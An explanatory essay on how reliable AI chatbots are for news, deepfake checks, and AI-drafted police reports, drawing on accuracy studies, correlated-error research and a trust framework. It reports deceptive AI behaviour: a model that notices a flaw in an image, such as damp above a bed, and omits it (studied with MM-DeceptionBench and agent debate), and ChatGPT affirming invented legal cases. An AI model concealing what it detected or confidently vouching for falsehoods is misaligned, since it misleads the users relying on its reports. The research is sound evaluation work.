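In 2025 journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC, reports the results. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

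The 45% figure overstates how often the assistants got events wrong, since an answer can describe an event correctly but credit the wrong newspaper. The 20% figure is closer to the true rate. The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news.

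Later models did much better on a different test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. They drew each day's questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages and let the chatbots search the web. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. The four companies that make these chatbots have all since released stronger models.

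On another day in April, the researchers asked the chatbots questions both with and without five answers to choose from. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, as they do for ordinary users.

Every model made the most mistakes in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The chatbots understood Hindi but often failed to find the local report. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one model found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Over 70% of all wrong answers occurred because a chatbot found either nothing relevant or a related source with different details. People therefore have reason to trust a chatbot less about an event that few outlets have covered.

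Chatbots were much less accurate when the question itself contained a small mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some questions about American and Canadian news, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Noticing the mistake didn't always prevent a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but got only 55% of the answers right, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and often found the correct facts anyway. Someone who has just watched a misleading clip is likely to ask this kind of question, because the clip has supplied the false detail.

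Tests built around falsehoods give very mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. But Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda when NPR and NewsGuard asked them 30 questions based on it. The AI summaries that appear unrequested above search results were less reliable, a difference people may miss if they think of all these products as "the AI".

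Accuracy can also vary with the date. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking charity's benchmark, describes ten weeks of asking leading models the same questions every day. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. They also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country.

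### "Is this real?"

Chatbots have done much worse when asked whether a video is genuine. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), published in January, reports NewsGuard's test of 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks with a free tool and asked each chatbot two questions about every video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the video as AI-made in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. NewsGuard didn't name the versions, but The Decoder presumed they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

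The test included no genuine videos, so it can't show how often the chatbots would have called real footage fake. But its results put an upper limit on how much a viewer could learn when a chatbot doesn't identify a video as AI-made. If Grok never called a genuine video AI-made, such an answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 in favour of the video being genuine, which would raise a viewer's confidence from 50% to 51%. For Gemini, it would rise to about 56%. Any false alarms would lower both figures.

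The chatbots rarely disclosed that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT lacks this ability. Gemini correctly identified all five images it was shown from Google's own generator, which adds an invisible SynthID mark to its images. A user who had seen Gemini succeed with those images might easily trust it about a Sora video, which has no SynthID mark.

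In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began testing chatbots on false claims in circulation. Shortly before publishing their own findings on each claim, they put a neutral question about it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, many about pictures and video. ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow matched a video an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and it repeated this after Full Fact had published a correction.

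Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that it had reached the models through developer channels instead of the ordinary apps. OpenAI added that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts, not the image or video files. Google said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online, and several chatbots had already given corrected answers that cited them. A chatbot's accuracy a week after an event may therefore depend on work that journalists did without its help on the first day.

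### Following, ignoring and checking

In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 adults by the consumer organisation Which?, about half of British AI users said they trust the information they get from AI to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two thirds of frequent users. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots have come across information they thought was wrong, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true. Neither survey shows whether people trust chatbots too much, because that depends on which answers they believe.

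Suppose a chatbot gives three people the same 100 answers about disputed footage, and 70 are right. Amy believes all of them. Ben has read that chatbots are right 70% of the time, so he believes 70 answers chosen at random, of which about 49 are right. Carla looks up the sources and believes 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts the same share of answers as the chatbot gets right, but about 30% of what he believes is false, the same as for Amy. For Carla, it is only about 9%. Ben and Carla would still score almost the same in an experiment that measured only how often people accepted the answers, because he accepted 70 and she accepted 69.

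Researchers have long observed people trusting automated systems both too much and too little. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) reviews work on "automation complacency", in which people defer to faulty recommendations, and "algorithm aversion", in which they reject a system that is better than they are after seeing it make minor errors. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that, according to the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), people follow wrong advice because they miss the signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

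Citations could help people decide how far to trust an AI answer, but only if they open them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). People also trust AI answers more or less depending on the news brands that appear in them (Reeves, 2026, *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*). Most readers therefore seem to rely on the name of the source without checking it, which is a mistake when the cited article doesn't support the answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe a test in which three legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that didn't support the point.

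A chatbot that cites sources more often isn't necessarily right more often. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and ranked third. The comparison covers only six chatbots, so it can't rule out a modest link between citation and accuracy. It also compares different chatbots, whereas a user needs to know whether her own chatbot's answers are more often right when they cite a source.

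Stated doubts have a similar weakness, because users have to be able to interpret them. Karnatak and colleagues report on AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a fixed set of documents. When it held about 50 reports, it declined to answer between 40% and 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. Once it held more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that evidence was missing. The researchers observed a system in use, so other improvements may also have changed users' minds. But the users' reaction makes sense, because they learn almost nothing from a warning attached to nearly every answer.

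Experiments have also found that explanations and displays of confidence change how much people rely on a system. Karnatak and colleagues point out that this doesn't show people have better grounds for relying on it. Someone may accept a correct answer because they examined the evidence or because the page looked authoritative. ChatGPT's account of the Glasgow fire gave a date, a street and the name of a news outlet, so it would have looked better explained than an honest "I don't know".

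### Seeing correctly and misreporting

All these figures count wrong answers without distinguishing their causes. A model may misread an image, or read it correctly and still give a misleading report. *Debate with Images*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies the second failure, in which a model may hide an important fact it has detected, exaggerate what the image shows, or invent details.

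Suppose a landlord asks a model to describe a bedroom from a photograph for a holiday listing. The photograph shows a damp patch above the bed, but the description mentions only the morning light. If the model answers "a damp patch" when someone asks what is on the wall, a failure to recognise the patch can't explain the omission. This doesn't settle whether the model intended to mislead, but a guest who books the room has the same complaint either way.

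This failure makes ordinary accuracy tests less reassuring. Someone could show the model a thousand bedrooms, ask neutral questions and find that it spots damp 98% of the time. That result would be little evidence of how accurate its descriptions are when it writes for landlords who want bookings. To decide how far to trust a description, the guest would have to know how reliably the model reports damp when its instructions discourage mentioning it.

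The researchers built MM-DeceptionBench, a collection of situations involving images, to test for such behaviour. To expose it, they propose having several AI agents argue opposing sides of the same case, each supporting its claims with visual evidence. In the bedroom case, one agent might argue that the listing is fair, while another might point to the stain and argue that it misleads. The method can reveal misleading answers that a single AI judge might miss, because that judge may rely on a fluent description without checking the image.

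A debate still requires one of the agents to see the stain. It also checks claims only against what the image contains. If a rival landlord had added the stain with an image editor, the agent who pointed to it would have strong visual evidence for a false claim.

### Why a second chatbot adds little

A woman who receives a clip of her mayor taking a bribe might ask two chatbots whether the story is true. If two strangers who had been in the room independently confirmed it, she would have good reason to believe them. Agreement between the chatbots may be weaker evidence, because they may have learned from much of the same text and their searches may return the same articles. In Full Fact's test, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified the same fake photograph of a window on a Ryanair plane as genuine.

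Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. In the experiments, ρ averaged about 0.25 for models' written answers.

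As an invented example, suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the mayor took the bribe, and each chatbot confirms 90% of true stories and 10% of false ones. One confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises her estimate to 50%. If the chatbots' errors were independent, both would confirm a false story 1% of the time, and two confirmations would raise her estimate to 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both confirm a false story 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25% of the time. Assuming the same correlation for true stories, two confirmations raise her estimate to only 74%.

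Choosing chatbots from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used readings of models' internal activity to compare pairs within one model family with pairs from different families. By one method, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more, so a user would often do better with a single, more accurate chatbot than with two different ones.

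Larger groups of models run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r].

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

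Agreement among the models is still some evidence that they are right. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority votes on all the questions. But nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they were unanimous. Human judges make shared mistakes too. On the same measure, Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so they were far from independent, though much less alike than the models. Witnesses to a crime can also share a poor view of the event or talk to each other before the police arrive.

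AI models often make the same mistakes, and better models may do so more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

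All these tests used written questions, so the correlation may differ for footage. However, three leading models made the same mistake about the photograph of ploughing horses.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true one. The check then catches 6 of the 10 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejected the true claim, so the answers don't show that both models are wrong. A driver could use the same check on dashcam footage by asking in separate conversations whether the van was turning left and whether it was turning right. Two yeses would show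 that the answers were unreliable, though a single yes could still be wrong.

### Three conditions for relying on a system

Karnatak and colleagues ask what an AI system must provide before someone in a high-stakes job is justified in relying on a particular answer. They start from the idea that a trustworthy informant is competent and responsive to the people who depend on her. They don't assume that an AI system has beliefs. They take a basic level of accuracy for granted and set three further conditions.

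The first is epistemic humility, which means that a system shows its limits when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Karnatak and colleagues consider this a second failure of humility, because a system should still show its uncertainty when a user asks for confirmation.

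The second condition, epistemic access, means that users can find out what supports a claim, see why the system chose that source, and challenge the result. A list of links doesn't meet this condition if no one has time to check them.

Resistance to epistemic injustice means a system doesn't discount people's knowledge because of who they are. The idea extends Miranda Fricker's work on prejudiced hearers. In one example, models gave fuller medical guidance when the same facts appeared to come from a doctor instead of a patient.

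On their view, a system must reach an adequate level on all three, and doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. This seems too strict as a general rule. If a blind man's sister has checked 1,000 of his app's descriptions and found 980 correct, he has good reason to rely on the app, even if he can't inspect how it recognised a van. The conditions are more convincing where a system has no such record, or where one mistake can do serious harm to someone who never chose to use it. They also don't specify what level is adequate, so two people could accept the framework and still disagree about the same product.

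### Police reports drafted by AI

An arrested driver is in that position. Some software now drafts police reports from body-camera audio. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers estimated that one such system saved them about 22 minutes a report, or 42% of the usual writing time. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts rated the assisted ones higher for terminology. But Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, cite a randomised trial that found no change in completion time when officers used a drafting tool. They also point out that researchers judged such tools by adoption and time saved, without checking whether each reported event was in the recording.

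Mustafa and Husain carried out that kind of check on experimental systems that analyse video as well as sound. They used 27 publicly released British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. Their own system, which included GPT-5, did best on five of six measures. Even so, the recordings didn't support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of what people said to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer. The recordings were often of severe or high-profile incidents, and no police force has used the system, so these rates may not apply to drafts of routine reports.

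Attributing words to the wrong speaker can change what a report means. If a second officer says "the knife was under the seat" and the draft attributes the words to the driver, the officer's observation reads like the driver's admission that he knew about the knife. If errors occurred independently at this rate, only 27% of reports quoting four statements would attribute all four correctly. Errors would probably cluster, though, since every system that Mustafa and Husain tested did worse with noisy audio. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) likewise found that automatic transcription worked well for routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes. The drafts are therefore likely to be least accurate about struggles and shootings, where courts most need an accurate account.

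To reflect the limits of its audio, a draft would have to mark where speech is unclear or the speaker is uncertain, and leave out what sound can't reveal. A recording of an officer shouting "stop reaching" can't confirm that the driver reached for anything. A draft that turns the shout into "the driver reached under the seat" treats the officer's claim as a fact.

For readers to have access to the evidence, each sentence would need a link to the moment in the recording that supports it. The systems that Mustafa and Husain tested attach a time to every event and statement for this purpose. But people may not follow the links. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings averaging about 15 minutes, and officers said prosecutors were often unable to view the footage. Watching an average recording would take about two thirds of the 22 minutes that a draft is supposed to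 save. The driver's lawyer needs the links as much as the officer does, because she has more reason to look for mistakes.

The third condition is the hardest for such a tool to meet. An officer can correct the draft before signing it, but the driver may not see it until the case reaches court. Mustafa and Husain note that earlier audits found speech recognition less accurate for some groups than for others. If the software often mishears people with the driver's accent, it will misreport his words more often than the officer's, and the officer may not notice the errors.

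All this assumes that the recording is available and that people accept it as genuine. Suppose the driver says that somebody cut out the part where he put up his hands. If he is right, the draft would omit that moment too, because the software worked from the cut version. The draft's agreement with the recording is therefore no evidence that the recording is complete.

The officer's memory could be a separate source, but only if she wrote it down before reading the draft. If she reads the draft first, she may later remember what she read. In court, she might then vouch for the recording because it matches her memory, even though that memory came partly from a draft based on the recording. Writing a few sentences in her own words first would preserve what she remembered independently, including anything that conflicts with the recording.

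If the police don't keep the recording, the links in even a careful draft stop working, and nobody can check whether the driver really mentioned a knife. The officer's signature makes her responsible for the report, but if it turns out to be false, she can say that the software made the mistake and she overlooked it. The original draft and a record of her changes could show whether a false sentence came from the software or from her, but not who mentioned the knife. The driver would have only his own testimony to dispute a report that seems to quote a recording.
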